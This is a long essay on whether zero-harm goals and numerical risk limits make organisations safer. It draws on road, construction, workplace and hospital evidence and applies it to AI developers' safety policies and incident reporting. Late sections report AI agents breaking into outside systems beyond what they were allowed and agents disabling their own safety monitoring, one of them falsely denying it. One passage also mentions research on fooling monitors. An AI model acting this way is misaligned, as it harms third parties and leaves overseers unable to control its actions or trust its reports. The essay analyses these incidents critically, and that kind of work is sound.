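Swedish roads show how much the lowest band matters. In 2019, 223 people died out of a population of about 10.3 million, an average risk of about 1 in 46,000, which is in the middle band. If deaths fell to ten a year, the average risk would be about 1 in a million, and the authorities could largely stop trying to reduce it under the British model, while under Vision Zero all ten deaths would still count as failures.

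Tingvall himself has since argued for a numerical level of risk. In *The Concept of "Acceptable Risk" Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*, Tingvall and Lie (2021) observe that aviation, rail, medicine and workplaces set acceptable risk levels in advance, because the people at risk are passive potential victims. Road users are traditionally seen as active participants who accept the current danger, but Tingvall and Lie think most of them are passive too. If governments applied the levels used elsewhere to roads, they would aim for a risk 100 to 1,000 times lower than today's.

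For Sweden in 2019, the proposed level would have meant between two deaths a year and one death every four or five years. Safety would also become what Tingvall and Lie call a boundary condition. Planners would have to meet the required level of safety before weighing a road's costs and benefits, instead of counting safety as one of the benefits. The proposed level is close to zero but not zero, and Tingvall apparently saw no conflict between it and the aim of zero.

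### An illustrative policy for an AI developer

The policy below is an illustration with invented numbers. It continues the earlier example of a biological attack, in which safeguards stop 18 of 20 terrorist groups a year and each of the other two has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success.

| Part of the policy | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Aim | No catastrophe to which the company's models contribute |
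| Annual limit | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people; the government sets the limit and an independent body estimates the risk |
| Required safeguards | The best that any developer has shown to work, plus any other measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion |
| Interim targets | Safeguards stop 95 percent of groups by the end of 2028 and 99 percent by the end of 2030 |
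| Power to halt | The company's safety officer or the regulator can stop a release or a training run, and only the regulator can let it resume |

The company starts exactly at its limit, since

20 × 10% × 1/20,000 = 1/10,000

If it meets its interim targets and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 1 in 20,000 by the end of 2028 and 1 in 100,000 by the end of 2030.

But the company will also want to release more capable models. Suppose that in early 2029 it has a model that would double the chance of success for any group that gets past the safeguards. With 5 percent of groups getting past, the yearly risk would go back up to 1 in 10,000. A company with only a numerical limit could release the model and undo the earlier reduction in risk. Under the combined policy, it would first have to show that there was no reasonable way to avoid the increase, such as stopping 97.5 percent of groups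 or removing some of the model's knowledge of biology.

A company that exceeded the limit would have to stop, while one that stayed within the limit but missed an interim target would have to explain why and publish a new plan. If missing a target also meant stopping, companies would choose targets they were sure to meet.

The company would also have to count risks that it moves elsewhere. Kletz gives the example of the chemical plant at Flixborough in England, where an explosion killed 28 people in 1974. The owners rebuilt it with a less hazardous process, but this required a raw material that another plant made by a process at least as dangerous as the original. An AI developer could make the same mistake by handing its riskiest research to a contractor.

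The power to halt would be a large change from current practice, since the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether their own companies' safeguards are good enough. The numerical limit in the illustration covers only one kind of attack. For extinction, the policy would need a prohibition until somebody can verify compliance with a limit as low as Stuart Russell's.

### Whether the limit would replace the aim

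One objection is that people would try only to meet the limit and forget the aim of zero. A manager who can lose a license for breaking the limit will watch it closely, and may have little attention left for a goal with no deadline. Researchers who study public agencies call it goal displacement when staff treat a measurable substitute as the goal itself. Stanley and colleagues suspect that some companies have forgotten what their own risk targets mean.

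The usual reply is that operators have a legal duty to reduce risk even when it is below the limit. A British company whose risk is in the middle band still has to explain why it didn't install a device that its competitors use. This reply is convincing where inspectors know the technology well enough to ask about the missing device. It is less convincing for frontier AI, because many of the people with that knowledge work for the developers.

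The opposite objection is that announcing a goal of zero may change nothing if the limit determines what a company may do and the law determines which safeguards it must add. One British construction program, called "Beyond Zero", described zero accidents as "a soft target", although construction is one of the country's most dangerous industries.

One can test whether the aim matters by looking for a decision that would have been different without it. In the illustration, the aim kept the company from offsetting its safety gains with a more dangerous model. A skeptic could object, largely correctly, that a strict ALARP duty would have the same effect without mentioning zero.

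A zero aim makes a clearer difference at very low risks, where the British model lets operators stop reducing them. This matters little for most hazards but a great deal for extinction. A 1 in 2 million chance per year of killing everyone would put each person's risk in the lowest band but would still mean 4,000 expected deaths per year. A developer with a zero aim would have to keep working to reduce that risk.

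### Who may set a limit for everyone else

The hardest objection is that most of the people who could die in an AI catastrophe have no say in how much risk a developer runs. Even if regulators set the limit, as Koessler and colleagues prefer, an American regulator has no mandate from people in Kenya or Brazil.

Workplace regulators have partial answers. The British limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers, who are paid and usually know more about the danger. When HSE set limits for toxic substances in workplace air, one committee judged the scientific evidence and another weighed the social and economic costs. Employers and employees had representatives on both committees, and HSE then consulted the public. No comparable procedure exists for everyone an AI catastrophe could affect.

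Public consultation can also produce a less safe result. Western Australia consulted more than 4,000 people while preparing its road safety strategy for 2008 to 2020. Researchers had recommended lower speed limits, which they estimated would prevent 1,600 deaths and serious injuries over 12 years. The state's Road Safety Council didn't introduce them, because too many people objected.

Supporters of the combination can reply that people already bear the risk, and that a limit would at least cap it. The zero aim also helps, because a company that has promised to keep working toward zero can't claim that the public has accepted whatever risk remains. Requiring everyone's consent would also let one person block any power station.

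This reply is weaker when the people in danger get few of the benefits. Hansson has proposed weighing costs and benefits separately for each group, so that a large gain for investors can't cancel out a danger to farmers who never use the product. A government that took this approach would have to ask what risk the people who gain least from AI could reasonably accept, and that risk would probably be much lower than the 1 in 10,000 in the illustration.

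## Does refusing to accept deaths make organizations safer?

A policy that combines a numerical limit with an aim of zero relies on the aim to keep people reducing the risk once it is within the limit. That works only if a goal nobody expects to reach makes people try harder, or at least doesn't make them give up. There is some evidence on whether it does, because psychologists have studied hard goals since the 1960s and employers have tried zero goals for decades.

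### What hard goals do to effort

People given a specific, difficult goal usually do better than people told only to do their best, according to a 2002 summary of 35 years of research by the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham. The average advantage ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations in different reviews of the experiments, enough to lift an average performer to between the 66th and 79th percentile. In a field study from the 1970s, Latham and a colleague studied drivers who were loading logging trucks to about 60 percent of the legal weight. After the drivers got a goal of 94 percent, their loads rose to about 90 percent within months.

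Performance kept rising with the difficulty of the goal until people reached the limit of their ability or lost commitment. People also needed feedback. The drivers knew how to fill a truck, had agreed to try, and could check the weight of every load. A site manager trying to prevent deaths gets much poorer feedback, because most building sites have no deaths in a given year whether or not they are managed well.

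Hard goals help less when a task is complex, and they can do harm when it is also new. In 1989 Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman gave beginners a simulated air traffic control task and found that a performance target got in the way of learning it, so that beginners told to do their best performed better. Locke and Latham recommend learning goals for such tasks, like finding a certain number of ways to do the job. Much of AI safety is like this, since researchers are still looking for methods that work. A goal of finding five ways to fool a monitoring system gives a researcher clearer direction than a goal of zero catastrophes.

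### Goals that look impossible

In management, a stretch goal is one that nobody yet knows how to reach. Jack Welch introduced stretch goals at General Electric in the early 1980s, when he was its chief executive, hoping that employees would look for new methods instead of refining old ones. Southwest Airlines had earlier set out to get its planes ready for their next flight in ten minutes, far less time than its competitors took, and it succeeded.

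Sim Sitkin and colleagues argued in 2011 that a stretch goal is likely to help an organization that has recently done well and has resources to spare. Its people tend to see the goal as an opportunity, and they can recover from failed experiments. In an organization with neither advantage, people are more likely to become afraid or to gamble. Yet Sitkin and colleagues thought struggling organizations were the most tempted to set such goals.

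In 2017, Michael Shayne Gary and colleagues tested stretch goals by having people run a simulated company. The goals didn't raise average performance, but results varied more than they did under moderate goals. A few participants did very well, while many dropped the goal for an easier one of their own or just tried to avoid bankruptcy. Participants who were far short of the goal also became more willing to take risks.

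In a safety program, more variable results would be bad even if the average stayed the same, because one terrible result can outweigh many good ones. But the participants were pursuing commercial goals, and people trying to prevent deaths have less reason to gamble. The experiment may apply more directly to AI developers' goals other than safety. A company that wants to build superintelligence before its competitors already has a stretch goal, and its staff may take more risks if they think they are losing.

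### Whether zero makes workers cynical

Robert Long, an Australian safety consultant, thinks zero-harm goals do psychological damage. In a 2012 book on zero harm in mining and construction, he argued that unachievable goals make people frustrated and cynical and prepare them to fail. He wrote that only machines and gods can manage absolutes, and that even machines wear out. He also objected that aiming for zero means trying to avoid something, which he considers less inspiring than trying to achieve something.

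Defenders of Vision Zero reply that Long has no evidence that zero programs have these effects. They also point out that almost any goal of avoiding something can be restated as a goal of achieving something. Resistance movements in the Second World War wanted to end an occupation, which is the same as wanting to live in a free country, and few people would say this goal failed to inspire them.

The reply about wording is convincing. The reply about evidence is weaker, because Locke and Latham found that a hard goal stops working once people are no longer committed to it. Nobody has measured well how often that happens under a zero program. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, suggests that some people may become more committed to safety, while others may detach themselves from a goal they think is unattainable in such a dangerous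 industry.

Some construction workers also like risk, and *The vision of zero risk tolerance in craft workers and operatives* suggests that this is partly why they chose a trade that involves climbing tower cranes and working on high scaffolds. The paper draws on interviews with six site workers, who also described pressure to produce and to work fast. Six interviews are too few to show how common such pressure is. But a worker who passes a "Zero Harm" sign on the way in and then hears from the foreman that the floor must be finished by Friday will probably pay more attention to the foreman than to the sign.

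### Employers that chose zero

Supporters of zero goals often cite Finland, where the national institute of occupational health and 21 companies started a Zero Accident Forum in 2003. By 2020 it had 440 member workplaces with about 450,000 employees, or 16 percent of the country's workforce. Members reduced the rate of accidents that keep people off work, and non-members did less well on average.

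The Finnish Vision Zero Forum, as the network now calls itself, says a workplace can join whatever its safety record, as long as it commits to continuous improvement. But supporters think a zero goal works because of commitment, and a committed employer would probably have improved without joining. Some employers may also join after a bad year. A factory that averages ten accidents a year and joins after a year with 15 will, on average, have a third fewer the next year even if it changes nothing.

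Members also share their methods and send the forum their accident data every year. When the forum asked in October 2023 why they belonged, the most important reasons included community, peer support and learning from others, as Vision Zero Global (2024) reports. A network like that might work just as well without the goal of zero. The forum also rates workplaces on safety, and in 2022 it put 54 of the 110 it rated in the top class, "In the World's Forefront of Safety". It rates only workplaces that apply, which makes that share less impressive.

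Gerard Zwetsloot, a Dutch researcher and longtime supporter of zero goals, led a study of 27 companies in seven European countries, published by the Dutch research organization TNO (2015). The researchers surveyed managers and workers and held workshops. They found that all the companies were strongly committed to zero accidents, often as part of their business strategy, and concluded that this commitment was the main reason for long-term improvement in safety.

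However, every company in the study had adopted a zero goal, so the researchers had no comparison group. Companies without such a goal might have been just as committed to safety and improved just as much. The researchers could learn how zero programs work in companies that take them seriously, which was their main purpose, but not whether those companies would have been less safe with a different goal.

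Shell's Lifesaving Rules took effect in 2008 as part of a strategy called "Goal Zero". By 2011, the company's rate of fatal incidents had fallen by 71 percent, compared with an average fall of 39 percent at other oil and gas companies. If they had all started at the same rate, Shell's would have ended at about half the others' average.

But Shell may have started with a higher death rate, which would have given it more room to improve. It acted because more than 350 of its employees and contractors had died since 2000, which it considered far too many. Shell also threatened to dismiss people who broke the rules, which an employer could do without mentioning a goal of zero.

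The most famous success was the construction of the London 2012 Olympic venues, where the public authority in charge took a "zero tolerance" approach to unsafe conditions. Over five years, 12,000 workers put in about 80 million hours and none died on the job, apparently a first for modern Olympic construction.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a project of that size with average safety would have had no deaths roughly 40 percent of the time. At 2,000 hours a year, 80 million hours is 40,000 years of work. In British construction at the time, a little over 2 workers in 100,000 died in accidents each year, which works out to about one expected death over the whole project.

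The low rate of injuries on the project is better evidence, because injuries are common enough to count. It suggests the sites were safer than most. But the client had public money, a worldwide audience and the power to choose its contractors. A builder on a thin margin could adopt the same slogan but would find it much harder to match the budget.

### Twenty British contractors

Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty, two British researchers in construction management, made a rare attempt to compare companies with and without zero programs. In *UK construction safety* (2017), they took 20 of Britain's largest contractors by turnover and used the companies' websites to decide which had such a program. They then compared deaths and serious injuries from 2011–12 to 2014–15. A critique by a firm of accident investigators, Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020),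 gives their results:

| | Zero program | No zero program |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 11 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty concluded that workers were slightly more likely to have a serious accident on a site run by a contractor with a zero program, though they urged caution.

The four deaths look damning but prove very little. The rates in the table imply that the nine companies with zero programs did about 58 percent of the work by value. If every pound of work had carried the same risk, the chance that all four deaths would occur at those companies is

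0.58<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percent. This assumes that the deaths were independent, but Neucom believes that three of them occurred at one company, Laing O'Rourke. In that case only two companies had any deaths. If we picked two of the 20 at random, both would come from the group of nine about 19 percent of the time.

Four deaths at 20 companies are probably too few to learn much from, because deaths fluctuate a lot even across the whole industry. British construction had 51 deaths in 2023/24, according to Loughborough University's *‘Even one is too much’*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that it had 25 two years later, against a five-year average of 37.

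The injuries are more informative because there were more of them, but they don't settle the matter either. Even if every injury was independent of the others, the results are consistent with a rate in the zero group anywhere from about 5 percent lower to about 45 percent higher.

Turnover is also a poor measure of how many people were at risk, since a contractor that builds expensive offices may need fewer workers per pound of turnover than one that builds roads. Researchers could use the number of workers instead. Twenty-one large contractors supplied accident data and headcounts, which totaled 195,746, for Build UK's *Accident Survey Report 2023/2024* (2025). About two-thirds of these people worked for subcontractors, so researchers would also have to decide whose accidents to count as the contractor's.

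Better data would not do much to show whether zero programs prevent deaths. If the programs prevented a quarter of deaths, a study comparing two groups of equal size would need about 390 deaths in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Recording that many would take more than a century if half of the contractors in Build UK's survey had zero programs and the others had the industry's usual death rate of about 2 per 100,000 workers per year.

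Neucom mainly objects to relying on the websites, because a company can advertise zero harm without practicing it. The safety director of one large contractor told a trade magazine that its version was "a form of window dressing for clients". Neucom thinks Laing O'Rourke was a similar case. It had a program called Mission Zero, but three workers died within 11 months in 2013 and 2014, and the courts found basic failures of safety management. In one case, concrete panels toppled onto a man in a factory where workers had already raised concerns. Neucom would therefore count Laing O'Rourke as a company without a zero program, which would leave one death in the zero group and three in the other.

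This correction would introduce a new bias. Much of the evidence that Laing O'Rourke didn't practice zero harm comes from investigations into the deaths. A company that was managed just as badly but had no deaths wouldn't have been investigated in this way and would have stayed in the zero group. If critics can reclassify a company after people die there, deaths can never count as evidence that zero programs fail.

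Company websites are also a reasonable basis for checking whether companies that announce a zero goal have fewer serious accidents. Doctors testing a drug include patients who forgot to take it, because they want to know what happens when it is prescribed to ordinary people. Similarly, if many companies adopt zero as a slogan and then neglect it, that neglect is part of the effect of an industry adopting zero. But Sherratt and Dainty's method can't measure what a zero program does in a company that takes it seriously.

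Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and prominent critic of zero goals, defended the study by Sherratt and Dainty. He thought they had done almost everything possible to deal with confounding factors in a real-world comparison, and called their work "a unique and important contribution". This is too generous, because Sherratt and Dainty couldn't visit the sites and couldn't separate the effect of a zero program from the quality of a company's ordinary safety work.

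Zwetsloot replied that the critics had found problems with how the idea was implemented, not with the idea itself. Sherratt and Dainty answered in *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles* that an idea so easy to misunderstand may not be much use in practice. They asked why supporters who believe that all accidents are preventable insist that zero is only a direction to work in. They also asked for evidence that companies with zero programs are safe because of the zero goal rather than in spite of it.

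By 2007, New Zealand Aluminium Smelters had a reputation as the safest smelter of its class in the world. Supporters of zero-harm programs present it as a success for the goal of zero harm. Sherratt and Dainty credit its record to its persistent use of an older method, in which engineers first try to remove a hazard and ask workers to be careful only as a last resort. Both explanations could be right, because the goal may be why managers kept paying for the engineering.

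In 2015 Laing O'Rourke replaced zero harm with an approach based on Dekker's ideas and concentrated on the risks that can kill. According to Construction Management, the construction union UCATT objected that small injuries matter to workers, who can lose a lot of pay. The three deaths are consistent with both the company's view that zero harm had been a distraction and Neucom's view that the company had never really tried it.

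Nobody has shown that adopting a zero goal reduces or increases deaths at work. Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues, who support Vision Zero, accept that setting the goal is not enough and that the results come from applying it systematically. The record on road safety is longer and includes far more deaths, but countries that adopted Vision Zero also changed their roads and cars. The best workplace evidence supports engineering, enforceable rules and attention from managers, which sometimes come with a zero goal.

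### What would carry over to an AI laboratory

A construction worker who takes a shortcut is often the one who gets hurt. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people outside the laboratory that caused it, while its staff would share the gains from an early release through their stock, their careers and the satisfaction of being first. Extinction would kill the staff too, but they would be weighing a small chance of it at some unknown date against the benefits of launching a product next month.

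E. I. du Pont, who founded a gunpowder mill in Delaware in 1802, required his managers to live on the site with their families, which gave them a very strong incentive to prevent accidents. Between 1802 and 1921 the mill still had 288 explosions, which killed 228 people, including several members of the du Pont family. There might have been more without the rule, but early gunpowder makers knew very little about preventing accidents, however much they wanted to. AI developers who sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe are in a similar position if they don't know how to control their most capable systems.

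The leading AI companies have the recent successes that Sitkin's theory calls for, but they may lack the spare resources. Their great deal of money counts as spare only if staff can use it on safety work that might fail. A company that needs every engineer and chip to keep up with its competitors has little to spare for that work.

A construction company can show that it means its zero goal by letting any worker stop a dangerous job, as Bechtel does. The equivalent at an AI company would be letting an engineer who finds a problem two days before a release delay it. Everyone else on the project would lose something, and they would remember whether the company later promoted the engineer. Outsiders rarely see such decisions, so they judge AI developers mainly by what the companies publish, as Sherratt and Dainty had to do with contractors.

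### Two resignations

Staff know more than outsiders about whether a company acts on its stated commitments, and in the autumn of 2026 two employees left AI companies and criticized them publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken" (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026). He had led the writing of the company's safety reports, so he was unusually well placed to compare them with what the company did.

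OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, speaking personally, shared Coxon's concern about extinction but considered current models low-risk. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

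The resignations are good evidence that Coxon and Robinson didn't trust their employers' commitments, because people seldom give up such jobs lightly. But they don't reliably show how many colleagues agreed, since satisfied employees have no reason to say so publicly, and worried ones may stay for the money or in the hope of changing things from inside.

Nobody can measure a company's safety by counting resignations, because a developer that hired nobody who cared about catastrophic risk would never lose anyone over it. In October, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many of them did, fewer people would remain to object, and resignations could become rarer even as the companies became less careful.

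An independent body could learn more by surveying all staff anonymously every year, much as Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed managers and workers. It could ask whether they believe the company would delay a profitable release for safety, and what happened to the last person who pushed for such a delay.

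## Do zero targets distort what gets reported?

Most of the evidence on zero programs comes from employers' own injury records. If a target of zero leads people to hide injuries, a company's figures can improve while its sites stay as dangerous as before. Managers also lose information they need to prevent accidents.

### How a count stops being useful

An employer usually starts counting injuries to learn where people get hurt. Because the count is easy to compare, executives begin ranking sites by it and then set a target. Later, a manager's bonus, a crew's prize or a client's decision about who may bid for a contract comes to depend on the target. A supervisor whose worker has cut a hand can then keep the count down by fixing the hazard, which might mean buying a machine guard and stopping work for a day, or by leaving the injury out of the log, which may cost nothing.

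A company can lower its reported injury rate without lying. Stitches count as medical treatment and adhesive strips only as first aid, so the choice between them can determine whether an injury must be recorded. The Safety Mag's *Three key problems with that one safety metric* points out that companies can also choose which contractors' hours to include. Ten injuries in 1 million hours make a rate of 2.0 per 200,000 hours worked. If the company adds 250,000 hours of contractors' desk work, the rate falls to 1.6 even though nobody is safer.

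This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once governments used them for control. The law describes a tendency, and its strength depends on how much people gain from a better number and how easily they can change it. Deaths are much harder to relabel than cuts, although *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* reports that Norwegian registers missed some fatal accidents at work.

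### How many injuries go missing

Researchers can measure underreporting by comparing employers' reports with records that employers don't control. In Michigan, an employer must notify the state within 24 hours if a worker is hospitalized overnight with an acute injury. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, checked three years of these notices against reports from the state's 134 hospitals. The two sources together listed 2,887 workers, and employers had reported 1,260 of them (44 percent).

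The true share was probably lower, because some cases must have escaped both sources. Hospitals had identified 2,238 of the workers, and employers had reported only 611 of those, or 27 percent. If employers were just as likely to report the cases that hospitals missed, the true total was about

1,260 / 0.273 ≈ 4,600

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* uses this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate that two national registers both missed 15 percent of injuries to people in standard jobs and nearly 23 percent of those to people in insecure jobs.

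The Michigan workers had broken bones, burns and head injuries, so employers can't have thought these cases too trivial to report. When inspectors visited 465 of the workplaces some months later, 53 percent of the employers had still not fixed the hazard.

Less serious injuries are also underreported. In *Establishment Characteristics in Injury Underreporting*, Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016) found that employers in Washington State included about 70 percent of eligible compensation claims in their answers to the federal injury survey. Many workers don't report their injuries to their employer at all. In *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20 and 91 percent of workers had not reported an injury or illness to their managers or a compensation program. The range is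 wide partly because the studies counted different things. The highest figure, for example, was the share of nursing home workers with back pain who hadn't claimed compensation.

None of this shows that targets cause underreporting, since some employers don't know the rules. Wuellner and Bonauto (2014), in *Employer Recordkeeping and Injury Reporting*, interviewed 110 participants from Washington workplaces and found that 90 percent weren't following the recordkeeping rules, in part because they confused recordable injuries with compensation claims. But workplaces with unreported claims were more likely to use injury figures to judge supervisors and the people who kept the records.

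### Rewards, discipline and pay

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed manufacturers for *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012). It estimated that 22 percent rewarded workers for low injury rates, and that nearly three-quarters of those rewarded them for having no reported injuries at all. Among contractors whose clients had asked for their injury rates before signing, 38 percent offered such rewards, compared with 13 percent of those whose clients had not asked.

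Several of the experts GAO interviewed thought these rewards discourage reporting, especially if a whole team loses its prize when one member gets hurt. The research was less clear. GAO found six studies of incentive programs, only two of which examined reporting. Neither found an effect, but both relied on what workers remembered or believed about reporting. Other studies found fewer injuries under incentive programs, but that could also happen if workers were hiding their injuries.

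Doctors and nurses see some of the injuries that employers leave out of their logs. More than a third of the health practitioners surveyed for GAO's *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process* (2009) had been pressured to give too little treatment so that the employer wouldn't have to record an injury. Workers themselves had pressured some of the practitioners. Of that group, 61 percent knew of incentive programs at the sites they served, compared with 41 percent of those whom workers hadn't pressured.

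Punishment may discourage injury reporting more than prizes do. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, surveyed 1,020 apprentices anonymously. Where employers disciplined injured workers or threatened to, 24 percent of apprentices thought their site reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48 percent elsewhere. Reporting was slightly higher on sites that gave workers prizes for low injury counts than on sites that didn't.

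That result counts against the theory that prizes suppress reports, but doesn't refute it. Contractors that can afford prizes may also be better organized, and one apprentice described crews saying, "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." The finding on discipline rests on only 70 apprentices, but it makes sense. Workers may feel they have no choice but to hide an injury if reporting it could lose them their job, whereas hiding one to protect a $50 prize means giving up medical care and compensation for very little.

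Differences by company size also suggest that prizes are not the main cause of underreporting. Large manufacturers are more than three times as likely as small ones to reward low injury rates, yet in both Michigan and Washington larger employers generally reported injuries more completely. Large construction companies in Washington were an exception. Construction clients often screen bidders by injury rate, so a contractor that reports more injuries can lose work worth far more than a prize.

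The most recent evidence comes from companies that began to put less weight on their injury rate. Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues (2025), in *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report*, surveyed 72 companies in an American construction safety alliance. A third tied pay to injury figures, mostly for managers. In a separate analysis of 29 companies and 2.4 billion hours of work, the researchers followed 13 companies that had concluded the recordable injury rate was a poor measure and had started to consider alternatives. The recorded rate at those 13 then rose by about 30 percent compared with the other companies.

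Oguz Erkal and colleagues think workers were probably reporting more of their injuries rather than suffering more. They may well be right, since recorded injuries also rose at one company after it stopped paying managers for a low rate. But when the recorded rate fell by 43 percent at companies that had adopted a tool for spotting hazards, they took it as a real improvement. They had reasons for interpreting the two results differently, but an injury rate can't show whether a change is in injuries or in reporting. To find out, someone would have to check whether hospital admissions rose along with the recorded injuries.

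### Whether zero is worse than another low number

A prize for zero injuries can give more crews a reason to hide injuries than a prize that allows a few. Suppose crews average one recordable injury per quarter and injuries happen at random. About 63 percent of crews will have at least one in a quarter, so they can win a prize for zero only by hiding injuries. If the prize allowed up to two injuries, only about 8 percent of crews would have to hide any to win. A prize for zero also gives a crew no further reason to prevent injuries once it has recorded one.

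A zero target tempts more people to hide injuries. But a prize for reaching any number well below the current one would have much the same effect, and a prize that shrinks a little with each injury would give people some reason to hide every one. People hide injuries because of what they lose by reporting them, and setting the target at zero mostly affects how soon they lose it.

Aiming for zero needn't have this effect if no reward is attached. Zero Defects asked workers to report whatever led to mistakes, and in Sweden the injuries used to judge Vision Zero are recorded by police and hospitals, not by the engineers who design the roads. Several companies in the construction alliance said a goal of zero serious injuries worked better than a goal of zero recordable ones. But executives can discourage reporting even without bonuses. One company complained of leaders "sending in the cavalry"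 whenever somebody needed medical treatment, and a worker who has seen this may treat the next cut at home instead of reporting it.

Nobody seems to have compared companies that declare a zero goal with companies that also pay staff for meeting it, so we can only guess how the goal alone affects reporting.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation shows that an industry can be intolerant of accidents and still get people to admit errors. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

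The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before analysts share their findings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The program has received more than 2 million reports.

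The program gives pilots a reason to report, which a promise not to punish them wouldn't do by itself. Nobody can use the reports to measure how often errors happen, because an unknown number go unreported, and a rise in reports might mean more errors or more trust. That is a reasonable tradeoff, since airlines can learn from a near miss without knowing how common it is.

### The argument over zero harm in hospitals

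Hospitals have tried to combine a zero goal with open reporting, and doctors disagree about whether they can. Supporters point to infections from catheters in large veins, which many doctors used to consider unavoidable. When about 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, adopted five simple precautions in the mid-2000s, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. A hospital that had accepted the old rate as normal would have had little reason to adopt them. In 2020 Tejal Gandhi and two colleagues argued for extending the zero goal to all harm, to staff as well as patients.

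The same year, the physician Eric Thomas argued in an editorial, *The harms of promoting 'Zero Harm'*, that the goal is out of reach and can itself do damage. In 2013, a review of patient safety in England led by Donald Berwick had called zero harm a worthy aspiration but recommended continual reduction of harm as the goal. Critics also worry that nurses will keep quiet about errors if their hospital is supposed to have none. The risk grows when money is involved, because doctors often have to judge whether an infection came from the catheter or from somewhere else in the body, and only infections from the catheter count against the hospital.

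Zero is a useful goal for an infection that staff know how to prevent and laboratory tests can detect, but it is riskier for "all harm", because hospitals discover much of that only if someone speaks up. American health inspectors reported in 2012 that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only about 14 percent of the harm to Medicare patients. Most of the rest went unreported because staff didn't think of it as something to report, so removing the fear of punishment would not have been enough to get it reported.

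### What AI developers have disclosed

AI developers now have incidents of their own to report. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

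Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic faulted the models' behavior as well as the misconfiguration, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. British government testers reported a separate case.

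These numbers don't show that Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's, because the companies run different numbers of agents, look for different things and decide for themselves what counts as an incident. A developer that had disclosed nothing might have excellent safeguards or might not have looked for incidents. Customers or regulators who ranked developers by their published incidents would repeat the mistake of clients who rank builders by injury rate.

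### Lawsuits and the duty to report

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over a July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November). Lawsuits like this give developers a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason not to record them. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how likely a hidden incident is to come out.

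Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in legal fees and lost business, and being caught hiding it would cost $100 million. A company that cared only about money would hide the incident if it thought the chance of exposure was below 10 percent. Adding the maximum fine of $1 million under California's SB 53 would lower that threshold only to 9.9 percent. Raising the chance of exposure would discourage hiding far more than a fine of that size.

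The victims of a break-in may discover it themselves, so a developer has a selfish reason to disclose it first. Incidents inside the company are a better test of its candor. On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring, and one of the agents had falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Outsiders would have had little chance of learning about these cases unless an employee told them. If such disclosures mainly bring bad publicity, other developers will disclose less.

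The law now requires developers to report some incidents. Under SB 53, they must tell California's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, and the code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. Starting in January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours.

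These laws are aimed at incidents that have done serious harm or come close to it. The United crew's near miss in 1974 hurt nobody, and an equally informative AI incident might fall outside the legal duty to report.

### How to pass a test without being safe

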